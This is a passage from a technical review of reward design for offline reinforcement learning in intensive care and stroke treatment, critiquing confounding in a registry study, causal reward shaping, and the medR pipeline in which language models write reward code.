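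Liu and colleagues found signs of this bias in their sepsis policies. Healthier patients had better outcomes despite receiving less treatment, and the estimated value of giving everyone minimal treatment was not significantly different from that of the clinicians' policy. The team improved the state instead of the reward, weighting the measurements before grouping patients so that the groups would correspond to treatments and outcomes. Patients with and without septic shock then shared a state less often, and those who did had received more similar vasopressor doses.

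### The stroke registry study

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Kihun Rhee of the South Korean medical AI company JLK investigates whether baseline prognosis can make a treatment policy look better than clinicians. The study uses data from 44,894 patients admitted with ischaemic stroke to 20 Korean hospitals since 2018. The policy chooses among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Rhee designed 14 rewards, most of them based on disability three months later, as measured by the modified Rankin Scale (mRS).

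Each result is the value of the learned policy minus the value of the physicians' policy, estimated by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and averaged over 15 training runs. The main comparisons all use conservative Q-learning with the same penalty weight, and Rhee trained a new policy for each reward.

With the standard reward, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for early neurological deterioration, meaning that the patient's stroke severity score worsened by at least 4 points within 72 hours. The apparent gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

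The next step was to remove baseline prognosis. A model made of boosted decision trees predicted each patient's mRS from 743 features, without the treatment variables, and explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new final reward was

r = −(mRS − predicted mRS) / 6.

The gain fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.132), and to 0.0025 (p = 0.291) when Rhee also subtracted the predicted risk of deterioration from the penalty.

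| | No deterioration penalty | Raw penalty | Penalty minus predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | Not reported |
| Outcome minus prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Rhee describes this part of the study as a two-by-two factorial experiment that crosses a raw or adjusted outcome with a raw or adjusted penalty, but the results omit one of the four combinations. The reported effects are a fall of 0.0101 from adjusting the outcome and an interaction of −0.0130. These instead match the first two columns of the table, which compare no penalty with the raw penalty.

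The main finding is that adjusting the outcome accounts for 218.6% of the fall in the gain from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The percentage is above 100 because adjusting the outcome lowered the gain by 0.0167, to below zero, and the gain then rose by 0.0090 when Rhee adjusted the penalty too. A share of a total is hard to interpret when the parts have opposite signs.

A second experiment used disability after one year as the outcome, for 35,744 patients from the same registry. The apparent gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the raw outcome and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after subtracting prognosis. The pattern holds for a later outcome, but this is not an independent replication because the patients and methods largely overlap.

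Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" and argues that a common safeguard, the E-value, does not detect it. The E-value measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The reward with the deterioration penalty had an E-value of 18.37, which would suggest a very robust result. But Rhee's conversion takes the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error, so it mostly measures statistical precision. Another choice of standard error in the same appendix raises the E-value to 302. A large E-value here is therefore weak evidence against confounding of any kind.

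The study provides good evidence that the learned policy offers no useful overall improvement. Rhee considers one mRS point, or 0.167 on this scale, the smallest difference that matters clinically, and the largest three-month gain is 6% of that. None of the five algorithm families tested in an initial screen did significantly better than physicians. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes for any of the three treatment comparisons.

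### Why the subtraction should have changed nothing

Rhee's explanation for the fall is less convincing. If the prediction depends only on what was known before treatment, subtracting it from the outcome adds γ × predicted mRS / 6 to each patient's return, whatever treatment the patient receives. The average mRS in this cohort is 1.7, so the adjustment adds about 0.28 to the values of both the learned policy and the physicians' policy. The gap between them stays the same, just as it does when potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each return.

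Rhee writes that such guarantees do not apply when the reward itself is confounded. But baseline prognosis cancels out when comparing policies that start with the same patients, so its presence in the reward does not by itself favor either policy. Something else must have changed the estimates, and there are several possible causes.

The adjusted reward also drops the standard reward's extra penalty for death and its bonus for a very good outcome. These differences affect the falls from 0.0069 to 0.0033 and from 0.0101 to −0.0065. They cannot explain every change, because in two other comparisons the rewards differ only by a prediction. In the one-year experiment the gain fell by 0.0137, and adjusting the deterioration penalty raised it by 0.0090. Rhee reports p = 0.279 for that rise, which is hard to reconcile with the two estimates' confidence intervals, since they barely overlap.

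The policies trained with and without the adjustment differ. Subtracting a function of the patient's state would not affect exact conservative Q-learning, but a neural network trained for a limited time can end up with a different policy. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% after the adjustment, which suggests that the new policy stayed closer to the physicians' choices. A policy closer to theirs will tend to show a smaller gain over them, with or without confounding. Dropping the death penalty also shrank the range of the final reward by almost 30%, so the same weight on the conservative Q-learning penalty has a stronger effect.

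FQE's estimates are imperfect. It has to learn how outcomes depend on severity before it can isolate the much smaller effect of treatment. If it learns this imperfectly, it attributes some of the effect of severity to the drugs that sicker patients receive. Subtracting a good prediction of the outcome based on severity leaves the network less to learn, which reduces this error. Rhee acknowledges that FQE may be unable to represent the true values.

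Rhee's main cross-check supports the same conclusion. It uses separate models to predict outcomes with and without a statin at discharge, and takes the difference as the statin's effect. That effect fell by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088, once Rhee subtracted prognosis. The same algebra applies here, although Rhee counts the drop as support from an independent method. Both models already use 719 of the 743 features in the prognosis model, so if they were exact, subtracting prognosis would have barely changed the effect. The two models probably did not adjust fully for severity, especially since only 4,403 of the 44,974 patients in this analysis went without a statin.

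The prognosis model uses 743 features, while the policy's state has 421. If the extra features influenced physicians' choices, the raw comparison mixes different kinds of patients, as in the invented example, and the subtraction removes real confounding.

However, some of the extra features may have been recorded after treatment began. The appendix describes the whole pool as available at admission, but it also says that Rhee removed discharge disability and length of stay from the pool to build the policy's state. The appendix mentions no such step for the prognosis model, which also includes the cause of the stroke, something doctors determine only at discharge. If discharge disability stayed in the prognosis model, the subtraction would remove part of any benefit from acute treatment, and the cancellation argument would no longer apply.

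Rhee examines whether the subtraction removes real benefits. In simulations with known treatment effects, the subtraction removed 24% to 26% of those effects, and a theoretical bound gave 27%. If the original gain of 0.0069 had been entirely real, about 0.0050 should have survived, compared with the 0.0033 observed. But this calculation ignores the other changes to the reward and the retrained policy.

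Incomplete adjustment for severity seems the most likely main cause, with some contribution from the retrained policies. That would be ordinary confounding by severity, not a separate kind arising from the reward. The study cannot separate the two contributions because it changed the reward and the policy together. Evaluating one fixed policy under both rewards would help, since any change in its advantage over physicians must then come from the evaluation or from information outside the state. Rhee rightly presents the subtraction as a stress test, not a measure of a treatment's true benefit.

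### Potentials that allow for hidden causes

Confounding also affects potentials estimated from records. It cannot change the best policy if the shaping is exact, but it can make the potential a poor guide. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim deal with this by calculating an upper bound on the best policy's value and using it as Φ.

The idea is to separate what the records show from what they cannot. Suppose clinicians choose treatment a in state s with probability P(a | s). The records show the average result R(s, a) on those occasions. On the others, some hidden factor may have led clinicians to choose differently, and nobody knows what treatment a would have done. The method assumes the best for them, namely the highest possible reward b followed by the best possible next state. The upper bound U then satisfies

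U(s) = max over a of { P(a | s) × [R(s, a) + E U(s′)] + [1 − P(a | s)] × [b + max U(s″)] }.

The algorithm starts at the last step, where no reward remains to be earned, and works backwards. If there are records from several groups of clinicians, it computes a bound from each group's records and keeps the lowest one for each state. It skips treatments that nobody tried, so the result is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if the best treatment appears in the data.

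In the simulated walking robot described earlier, the bounds are 9.5 for being stable and 9.0 for being unstable. Both are above the true values of 5.5 and 5.0, but the difference between the bounds is 0.5, the same as between the true values, so the shaping correctly rewards the robot for becoming stable.

The bounds may be much less informative for hospital treatment. For example, in a single decision where the outcome is survival, clinicians might choose dose A for 80% of patients, of whom 60% survive, and dose B for the other 20%, of whom 90% survive. The bound for A is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%, and for B it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 100 = 98%. B has the higher bound mainly because it is rare. If the records contain all 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors in some state, at least one has a probability of 4% or less, so the maximum bound is at least 96% however ill the patient is, and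 a potential that varies so little between patients gives almost no guidance.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim use the potential to help an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, receives the shaped reward, and adds a bonus that shrinks as it repeats the action. Overrating an action is useful here because the agent will then try it and learn its actual value. Li and colleagues prove that the bound on the agent's total loss during learning grows with the fifth power of the episode length, instead of the sixth, for actions the potential helps to rule out.

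They tested this in four grid worlds where wind can blow the agent off course. The agents that produced the records could sense the wind, but the learner could not. In the three worlds with lava, some of the recorded routes were safe only for an agent that knew when the wind had dropped. Potentials estimated in the usual way drew the learner towards those routes and slowed its learning, while the upper bounds led it efficiently to the best policy. In the fourth world, which had no lava, all the shaping methods did about equally well.

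*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. The equation is the same apart from a discount factor. The paper's full version derives the equation by putting the best-case reward and next state into the ordinary Bellman equation.

Any exact continuous action has probability zero, so the neural version uses a probability density in place of P(a | s), averages over recorded actions instead of taking the maximum, and takes the best nearby state instead of the best state anywhere. With these approximations, the result may no longer be a true upper bound, but the best policy stays the same.

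The experiments covered 18 settings, each hiding one or more sensor readings from the learner. On average, the best score with the causal potential was 1.29 times the score without shaping. One setting accounts for over half of that gain, and without it the ratio is 1.14. Potentials from conservative Q-learning, which ignores hidden causes, gave a ratio of 0.85. The causal potential helped most when the missing reading had a strong effect on the reward. For example, it raised a hopping robot's score from 1,450 to 2,762 when the robot could not sense its thigh angle. It made no difference when all the robot's joint positions were hidden.

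An agent with a memory of past readings averaged 1.93, though its results were erratic and it failed on most of the more complex robots. A running robot with a hidden joint angle scored 7,957 with memory and 2,055 with the causal potential. If past measurements reveal the missing information, adding them to the state can work much better than using reward shaping to compensate for its absence.

All of this learning is online, over one to three million steps in the robot experiments. A hospital algorithm that learns only from records cannot correct its optimism in this way. An upper bound is high by design, so it favours untried doses. A lower bound would be more useful for a cautious hospital policy, because it is calculated by assuming the worst about cases where clinicians chose something else.

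## medR, a reward built from potential functions alone

Most of the rewards described so far add intermediate feedback to a reward for survival, but Xu and colleagues' medR has no survival reward. A language model writes a potential function for a particular disease, and the reward at each step is the discounted change in that potential minus a penalty for the dose. This is the fullest clinical use of potentials so far, with experiments on sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. But Ng and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under a base reward. Without a base reward for survival, medR relies on the potential and the dose penalty to define the goal of treatment.

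### How medR selects a reward

The pipeline first computes the average, spread, and rate of missing values for every feature in the records, along with its correlation with death and with each treatment. A language model uses these statistics to pick the seven features that best indicate the patient's condition. Its instructions exclude fixed characteristics such as age. They also exclude features that closely follow a treatment, because a policy could raise its reward by changing those directly. The model repeats the selection several times, and a feature stays if it appears in at least 60% of the runs. Clinicians then check the chosen features and the model's reasons.

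The final list for sepsis has six features: SOFA, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure and heart rate. SOFA is an odd choice given the instructions, because part of the score rises with the vasopressor dose.

Next, the language model writes 20 candidate reward functions as Python code. Xu and colleagues cannot test these on patients, so they calculate the total reward each candidate would give every recorded stay. They then compute three correlations across patients.

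- The *survival score* is the correlation between total reward and an outcome measure G. A patient gets 1 point for surviving, plus the fraction of hours in which SOFA stayed within 2 points of its value at admission.
- The *confidence score* is the correlation with the average time since each feature was last measured, with the sign reversed. It favours rewards that give less credit when the information is old.
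- The *competence score* is the correlation with efficiency, which is the improvement in the patient's measurements minus 0.1 times the size of the dose.

The software discards any candidate that another beats on at least one of the three scores without doing worse on the others. It then picks the remaining candidate that comes closest to having the best value on all three.

As printed, the outcome measure penalizes recovery. A survivor whose SOFA stays at 12 throughout gets G = 2, while a survivor whose SOFA falls from 12 to 2 and is well below its starting value for three quarters of the stay gets only 1.25. This may be a misprint, since Xu and colleagues say the measure is meant to capture *increases* in SOFA.

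A more serious weakness is that a reward that only penalised doses would probably score well on these correlations. Sicker patients get more drugs and die more often, so such a reward would tend to be higher for survivors. It would also do well on the competence score, which itself penalises doses. The selection step is therefore poorly suited to detecting a dose penalty that outweighs the benefits of treatment.

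### The potential and the dose cost

The reward for one step is

R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a),

where C(a) is the dose cost and λ its weight. The potential is

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ w × S × U, summed over the chosen features.

Each feature has a weight w and a score S, which rates how healthy the feature's value is from 0 to 1. For a measurement that can be too high or too low, such as blood pressure, S is a bell curve around a target. For a measurement where lower is better, such as lactate, S decays as the value rises.

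U reduces the credit for old measurements. In Xu and colleagues' sepsis example, U = exp(−Δt/6), where Δt is the hours since the last real measurement. A reading from one hour ago has a weight of 0.85, and one from 12 hours ago has a weight of 0.14. The time decay δ(t) = 0.5^(t/48) halves the whole potential every 48 hours to discourage unnecessarily long stays.

The dose cost in the same code is

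C = 0.25 × (vasopressor level / 4) + 0.25 × (fluid level / 4),

with five levels from 0 to 4 and λ = 1. One hour of one drug at its lowest level costs 0.0625, and one hour of both at the top level costs 0.5.

The table applies the printed health scores to an invented, very ill patient, with the code's 0-to-1 scale converted back to clinical units.

| Measurement | Full score at | Patient's value | Score S |
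|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 0 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Base excess (mmol/L) | −2 | −7 | 0.14 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.6 or less | 4 | 0.31 |
| Urine output (mL) | 40 or more | 0 | 0.94 |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 75 | 55 | 0.54 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 85 | 120 | 0.18 |

The average is 0.40. Most of the scores look sensible, and the smooth curves avoid the sharp thresholds of the target-range bonuses. The exception is urine output, where a patient who produces none still scores 0.94. The code scales urine output from −3,000 to 4,400 mL, presumably because of errors in the data, and 0 and 40 mL are almost the same on that scale.

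The printed code also departs from the formula. It averages the health scores, giving fresher readings more weight, and then builds the potential from three equal parts: this average, the average freshness, and a part for light treatment. If all the readings are equally old, their age no longer lowers the health score. Freshness instead makes up a third of the potential, whatever the readings show.

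Clinicians tend to measure sicker patients more often, so rewarding recent measurements may also reward being ill. The policy doesn't order tests, so it cannot directly make measurements more recent, but it could still learn to prefer the doses that closely monitored patients received.

The code never calculates the part for light treatment, so it would stop with an error if run as printed. The prompt may have caused this omission, since it describes the dose penalty both as part of the potential and as separate from it. The team presumably ran a complete version.

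### The last state becomes the goal

Over a record with T steps, the potentials cancel in the usual way and the return is

γ^T Φ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ × (discounted dose costs).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, so a policy can affect only the final potential and the dose penalties. The best policy therefore achieves the best final measurements with the least treatment.

Ordinary shaping sets the terminal potential to zero, but in medR this would give every policy the same return from a given starting state. Like the log-odds reward of Peng and colleagues, medR learns from the final state's potential, which does not cancel. This can be reasonable if a team decides that the final measurements are the goal. But the learned policy then depends on how well those measurements represent what patients need, and errors in Φ can change it because they no longer cancel.

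If the process never ends, γ^T Φ(s_T, T) shrinks to zero and only the dose costs remain, so the best policy is never to treat. This matters for one of the paper's two proofs. Xu and colleagues argue that maximising medR's reward is equivalent to a constrained problem, in which a policy maximises "physiological gain" while keeping its total dose cost under a limit. They define the gain as

E[ Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) ], summed from t = 0 to infinity.

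With a bounded potential, this sum is −Φ(s₀), which no treatment can change. The algebra linking the two problems is correct, but the constrained problem has no gain to maximise. The other proof uses a finite record and correctly keeps the final potential. The paper describes the factor γ^T as an incentive to shorten the stay, but the factor does not distinguish a stay shortened by death from one shortened by discharge.

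### Working through the sepsis reward

The balance between the final potential and the dose penalties depends on the numbers in the code. With γ = 0.99 and a 48-hour half-life, the value of a given final state falls by about 2.4% with each extra hour. The table shows the most a perfect final state can add to the return, and how much the very ill patient above would gain by recovering fully instead of staying just as ill.

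| Record ends at | Perfect final state | Gain from full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 24 hours | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 48 hours | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 72 hours | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The gain from recovery is small because the health score makes up only a third of the potential. The score rises from 0.40 to 1, which adds 0.20 before the discount and the time decay.

Giving one drug at its lowest level for the first three hours of the stay incurs a penalty of 0.19, which is more than a perfect state at hour 72 can add to the reward. For the very ill patient, the penalty for even one such hour is nearly twice what a full recovery by hour 72 would add. Under this reward, giving the patient no treatment would usually be best.

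A much smaller cost weight λ would help. If 12 hours of one drug at level 2 produced a full recovery by hour 24, the drug would be worth giving only with λ below about 0.08. The code sets λ to 1.

The reward can also favour an early death. Suppose one patient dies at hour 24 with the worst possible measurements, all of them just taken. Freshness alone gives a potential of one third, which adds 0.185 to the return. Another patient starts in the same state, has the same total dose cost and reaches hour 72 in perfect condition, which adds at most 0.171. This comparison already favours the recovered patient, because it assumes the full score for the undefined part of that patient's potential and zero for the dying patient's.

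The problem is worse for longer records. The printed ventilation reward also has a 48-hour half-life, and the ventilation records run for up to 14 days. After one week, a perfect final state adds at most 0.016.

These numbers describe incentives, and nobody has shown that medR's policies withhold treatment from patients who need it. Xu and colleagues trained the sepsis and ventilation policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, which limits how far a policy can follow a bad reward. It might not stop a policy from withholding vasopressors, though, because sepsis records often show none being given. The medR policies tended to give lower doses than policies trained on the hand-written rewards. Xu and colleagues see this as avoiding over-treatment, but an excessive dose penalty would also lower doses.

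### The case for leaving out survival

Xu and colleagues knowingly give up the guarantee of policy invariance. They point out that it is useful only if the base reward already defines ideal behaviour, and they don't think mortality does. Because outcomes depend so much on how ill patients already were, an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone may develop what they call "superstitious learning". They therefore reward physiological improvement directly and use survival only to select the reward function.

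Survival is a very noisy training signal, and the final measurements contain more information about what treatment did. That noise is a reason to add a potential to a survival reward, but it does not show that survival is the wrong goal. If two policies lead to the same measurements at hour 72 but different numbers of deaths, medR's reward cannot distinguish between them, however much data is available.

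They also argue that a reward based on later outcomes introduces hindsight, because training should use only information available when clinicians made the decision. This seems to confuse the reward with the state. A policy must not use future information when it chooses a dose, but the purpose of reinforcement learning is to learn from what happened afterwards. medR's own reward uses the next hour's measurements.

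The argument about holding patients steady is stronger. medR removes the incentive to do this, because a difference in potentials does not keep adding up while a patient's condition stays the same, as a bonus for every hour in a target range does. Under the printed sepsis code, a patient who stays at a potential of 0.8 before decay loses about 0.02 in the first hour and less in each later hour.

The evidence that other policies hold patients steady is much weaker. Xu and colleagues cite the lower competence scores of rewards that combine survival with step-by-step feedback. Those scores measure how rewards correlate with the treatment clinicians gave, so they are not evidence of what a learned policy does.

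The dose cost is also reasonable, because if two treatments lead to the same measurements an hour later, the gentler one is usually preferable, and the measurements may not yet show the harm from excess fluid. Its weight is hard to choose, though. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the components "balanced and normalized", but components that each range from 0 to 1 are not balanced if one counts once and the other counts every hour.

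### Results on three tasks

The experiments use hourly steps and data from three databases.

| | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | MIMIC-IV | eICU | AmsterdamUMCdb |
| Patients | 7,501 | 2,168 | 857 |
| Features | 46 | 41 | 18 |
| Treatment | Fluids and vasopressors, 25 combinations | Pressure, oxygen and breath volume, 18 combinations | Fluid flow through the filter, 0 to 60 mL/kg/h |
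| Algorithm | Batch-constrained Q-learning | Batch-constrained Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |

An appendix gives MIMIC-III as the source of the sepsis data, so one of the two statements must be wrong. Xu and colleagues trained the policies on 70% of the patients, used 20% to choose and test the rewards, and tested the policies on the remaining 10%, so the dialysis results come from only about 86 patients.

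The medR paper compares medR with six other rewards. The first gave +100 for survival and −100 for death in intensive care, the second rewarded step-by-step changes in measurements (mainly SOFA for sepsis), and the third combined the two. For the fourth, a language model read each whole stay and divided +15 or −15 among the steps it identified as decisive. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max wrote the other two reward functions, each in a single attempt and without medR's structure.

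The table gives the estimated value of each policy by weighted importance sampling, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher is better.

| Reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Step-by-step changes | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
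| Survival and changes | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
| Language model scores each stay | −17.9 (−18.9 to −17.1) | −20.7 (−22.9 to −18.8) | −39.0 (−52.6 to −25.3) |
| Code by GPT-5 | −28.7 (−31.1 to −25.8) | −22.0 (−24.7 to −19.3) | −39.9 (−53.4 to −26.4) |
| Code by Qwen3-Max | −15.2 (−15.8 to −14.5) | −24.1 (−27.0 to −22.0) | −41.2 (−53.8 to −28.0) |
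| medR with GPT-OSS-20B | −12.4 (−13.2 to −11.6) | −18.4 (−20.1 to −16.7) | −39.5 (−52.4 to −26.6) |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

The paper reports gains over clinicians of 77.3% for sepsis, 66.7% for ventilation and 60.3% for dialysis. Most of these gains have little to do with medR, since the same calculation gives a gain of 75.9% in sepsis with the reward for step-by-step changes and 60.1% in dialysis with the survival reward. The percentages are also arbitrary, because the scoring scale's zero point has no clinical meaning. Adding 100 to every sepsis score would change medR's gain to 93% without changing the policies.

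medR compares best with the other rewards in ventilation, where its intervals are separate from those of the three hand-written rewards but overlap with those of the language model that scored each stay. In sepsis, medR's intervals overlap with the interval for step-by-step changes. In dialysis, the intervals of all the learned policies overlap, and the version of medR that uses GPT-OSS-20B has a lower estimate than the survival reward.

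A different language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the reward used for all these scores. Using one common reward is better than scoring each policy under its own, and DeepSeek-R1 was not used to train the policies. But the scores still do not measure deaths. Two language models given similar clinical material may generate rewards that favour the same measurements and penalise treatment above similar levels. If DeepSeek-R1's reward also penalises doses, policies that give less treatment would score higher whether or not patients did better.

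The importance weights are another concern. Among sepsis patients who survived, the medR policy with GPT-4 matched the clinicians' combined dose in 27.7% of hours. If hours were independent, the two would match for 24 hours in a row in fewer than one in a trillion stays. A strict calculation would give nearly every patient a weight of zero, so the estimates probably depend on how the team softened the policies or limited the weights. The sepsis intervals look too narrow for so little evidence.

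Agreement with clinicians does not clearly separate the rewards either. For sepsis survivors, it ranges only from 24.8% to 27.7% across the rewards. Agreement on vasopressors alone is about 78% for every reward, but in Jia and colleagues' cohort a policy that never gave a vasopressor would have reached 85%. The largest difference is in dialysis, where agreement is 66.4% for medR with GPT-4 and 50.8% for the survival reward, but the standard deviations across training runs are 8.4 and 16.0 points.

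Xu and colleagues also removed parts of medR one at a time. Replacing the potential difference had the largest effect in ventilation, where the survival score fell from 0.69 to 0.41 and the confidence score from 0.82 to 0.24. One likely reason is that without the difference, total reward grows with the length of the stay, which varies a lot in ventilation. In dialysis, removing the automated choice of features lowered the survival score from 0.60 to 0.50 according to the paper's table, or to 0.40 according to its text.

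This experiment tests reward functions, not the treatment policies learned from them. It also judges them by the same three scores used to select medR's reward. Xu and colleagues reply that they use the scores to choose between rewards, separately from training, and that they hold out some patients for testing. Holding out patients guards against overfitting, but a reward designed around freshness and low doses will still tend to do well on scores that measure those qualities.

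### Language models as reward writers

medR responds to Basu and colleagues' complaint that clinical reward design gets too little attention, and it borrows its main tool from robotics. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes reward functions as code for simulated tasks. It produces 16 candidates per round for five rounds, and each new round builds on the best-performing reward so far. The language model can make many mistakes because the simulator exposes them.

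In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a language model gets only one attempt at writing a reward function. They found two common faults. One is *reward flooding*, in which the agent collects plenty of intermediate reward without completing the task. The other is that the model misunderstands the variables its code receives. On a small grid with lava to avoid, agents trained on one-shot rewards succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents with no added reward.

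Their remedy was to train an agent briefly, check for signs of these faults and ask the language model to revise its code. On a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. But when they added the same written warnings to the one-shot prompt, the advantage of revision depended on the task and the model, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Clear instructions may therefore provide much of the benefit. The check for reward flooding also requires the agent's true success rate, which hospital records cannot supply for a new policy.

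medR's printed code seems to contain misunderstandings of this kind. The dialysis example sets the ideal potassium level at 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its own comments give a range of 2.5 to 9.03 mmol/L and a median of 4.2. On that scale, 0.42 is a potassium of about 5.2, which is high, while the normal value of 4.2 scores only 0.07. The language model seems to have divided 4.2 by 10 instead of using the range. High potassium is a common reason for starting dialysis, so this reward would penalise the treatment for working. The worst possible SOFA score in the same code still gets 0.91 out of 1.

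Xu and colleagues present these functions as samples, so the ones used in training may differ. But the errors are easy to miss in more than 200 lines of plausible code, and in the pipeline as described, clinicians check the features, not the code. Correlations across patients may not reveal the errors either, because a reward can have one badly wrong component and still be higher for survivors overall.

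One way to reduce the risk is to restrict what the language model may write. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), which trains teams of agents in a foraging game, only lets language models choose and weight interpretable components, which the software always combines into a potential. It also tests later changes against an unchanged control. A similar set of components for hospital use could include health scores that clinicians had already checked in ordinary units.

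Keeping the original reward gives stronger protection against errors in the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds an automatically generated potential to the task's own reward and requires a potential of zero in every final state. If medR did the same with a reward of ±100 for survival, the potassium error could slow learning or distort a policy trained too briefly, but it could not change which treatment is best. The dose penalty would remain part of the goal, and people could debate its size. At medR's printed rate, the penalty for one hour of one drug at its lowest level would equal the value of 0.03 percentage points of survival.

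*ClinSDT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later sepsis paper, cites medR but uses a small language model only to encode descriptions of the patient's condition. Its reward is a single hand-written line, the fall in the SAPS II severity score from one step to the next. Like medR's, this reward has no separate term for survival. It also omits the discount factor from the difference, even though the paper discounts returns at 0.99. A clinician can check that line in a few seconds, more easily than medR's code, but the only goal is again to lower a severity score.

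## Checking a shaped reward, and alternatives to writing one by hand

medR's printed code contains errors that its selection scores would probably miss, and few clinicians would spot them in 200 lines of Python. Better checks exist, and most of them need only the reward's formula and the records a team already has. Some researchers instead avoid writing the reward by hand, for example by learning it from discharge summaries or from the doses clinicians chose. Others keep a hand-written reward but limit what it can influence.

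### Checks that follow from the theorem

The most direct check is to split the reward into the base reward, a potential difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and a remainder. The theorem guarantees that adding the potential difference leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this guarantee doesn't cover the remainder, so the designers must either remove the remainder or justify it as part of the goal.

To do this, a team can look for the Φ that makes the remainder as small as possible over the recorded steps, with Φ fixed at zero where each record ends. For the lactate term of the 2017 sepsis reward, if Φ falls by k for each extra mmol/L and γ is 1, a jump in lactate from 2 to 6 gives a reward of −2.00 and a potential difference of −4k, which leaves a remainder of 4k − 2.00. If lactate then returns to 2 in four steps of 1 mmol/L, each step leaves a remainder of 1.52 − k. The remainders over the whole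 cycle add up to 4.09 whatever k is, so no choice of k can remove the gain from the cycle.

The check is useless if Φ is too flexible. With continuous measurements, two patients are almost never in exactly the same state, so a large neural network could fit a Φ that accounts for every reward in the records, including the faulty ones. It is safer to make Φ a simple function of the measurements in the reward, and to calculate the remainder on patients left out of the fit.

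Another way to find the same fault is to look for loops. The team applies the formula to a sequence that returns to its starting point, such as lactate readings of 2, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and adds up the rewards without discounting. A computer can also search the records by treating groups of similar patients as points in a network and the recorded steps as arrows between them, then using standard shortest-path algorithms to find any loop with a positive total. Negative totals matter too. Staying at the same SOFA score is the shortest possible loop, and a penalty at every such step favours ending the record early.

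The search has to leave out discounting because even exact shaping can give a loop a non-zero total when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a five-step loop that starts and ends at a potential of −40 gains about 2, which later shaping terms cancel. A missing discount factor therefore needs a separate check. The terminal potential also needs one, because a loop never reaches the end of a record. The network may also join steps from different patients into a loop that no treatment could produce.

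Retraining with the potential multiplied by 0, 1 and 10 can catch these other faults. If the shaping is exact, the best policy is the same at all three scales. The table shows the values of treating and masking in the treat-or-mask example, with the correct formula and with two of the errors described earlier.

| Treat / mask | Φ × 0 | Φ × 1 | Φ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shaping | 9 / 4.5 | 9 / 4.5 | 9 / 4.5 |
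| Discount factor missing | 9 / 4.5 | 9.3 / 5.4 | 12 / 13.5 |
| Record stops one step early | 10 / 5 | 12.7 / 13.1 | 37 / 86 |

The missing discount factor leaves the choice unchanged at the ordinary scale but reverses it at ten times that scale. A team that only compared shaped and unshaped training at the ordinary scale would probably not notice the omission.

Neural networks complicate this test because restarting the training can by itself change many recommendations. The team should therefore compare the disagreement across scales with the disagreement across restarts at one scale. It also has to keep the pessimism penalty and any reward normalisation fixed, or it will be testing those as well. A simple learner that stores a separate value for each state and recorded treatment gives a cleaner test of the formula. Passing the test is weak evidence that the formula is correct if the algorithm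 is so pessimistic that it mostly imitates clinicians whatever the reward.

None of these checks tests the base reward, so a reward that counts only deaths in intensive care could pass them all and still favour masking.

### Checks in published use

Policies should routinely be scored on survival, whatever reward they learned from, as Sukovic and Radanovic do. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* instead trains and scores its sepsis policy on the same quantity, the negative of the next SOFA score. In simulated stays, the learned policy scores −5.33, clinicians score −5.59, and a policy that picks among the nine treatments at random scores −8.27. The learned policy is clearly better than random at lowering SOFA, but the comparison doesn't measure deaths. Scoring all three on survival would be more informative, although deaths are noisy enough that it might not separate the learned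 policy from clinicians.

Researchers can also vary the weights in the reward and compare the resulting treatments. Zhao wants this to be a primary analysis and proposes that every study publish an "evidence card". The card would list each component of the reward with its scale and timing, report tests of different weights or time horizons, and give the evidence that improving any surrogate outcome benefits patients. Where people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao prefers to show the range of best available compromises instead of one weighted score.

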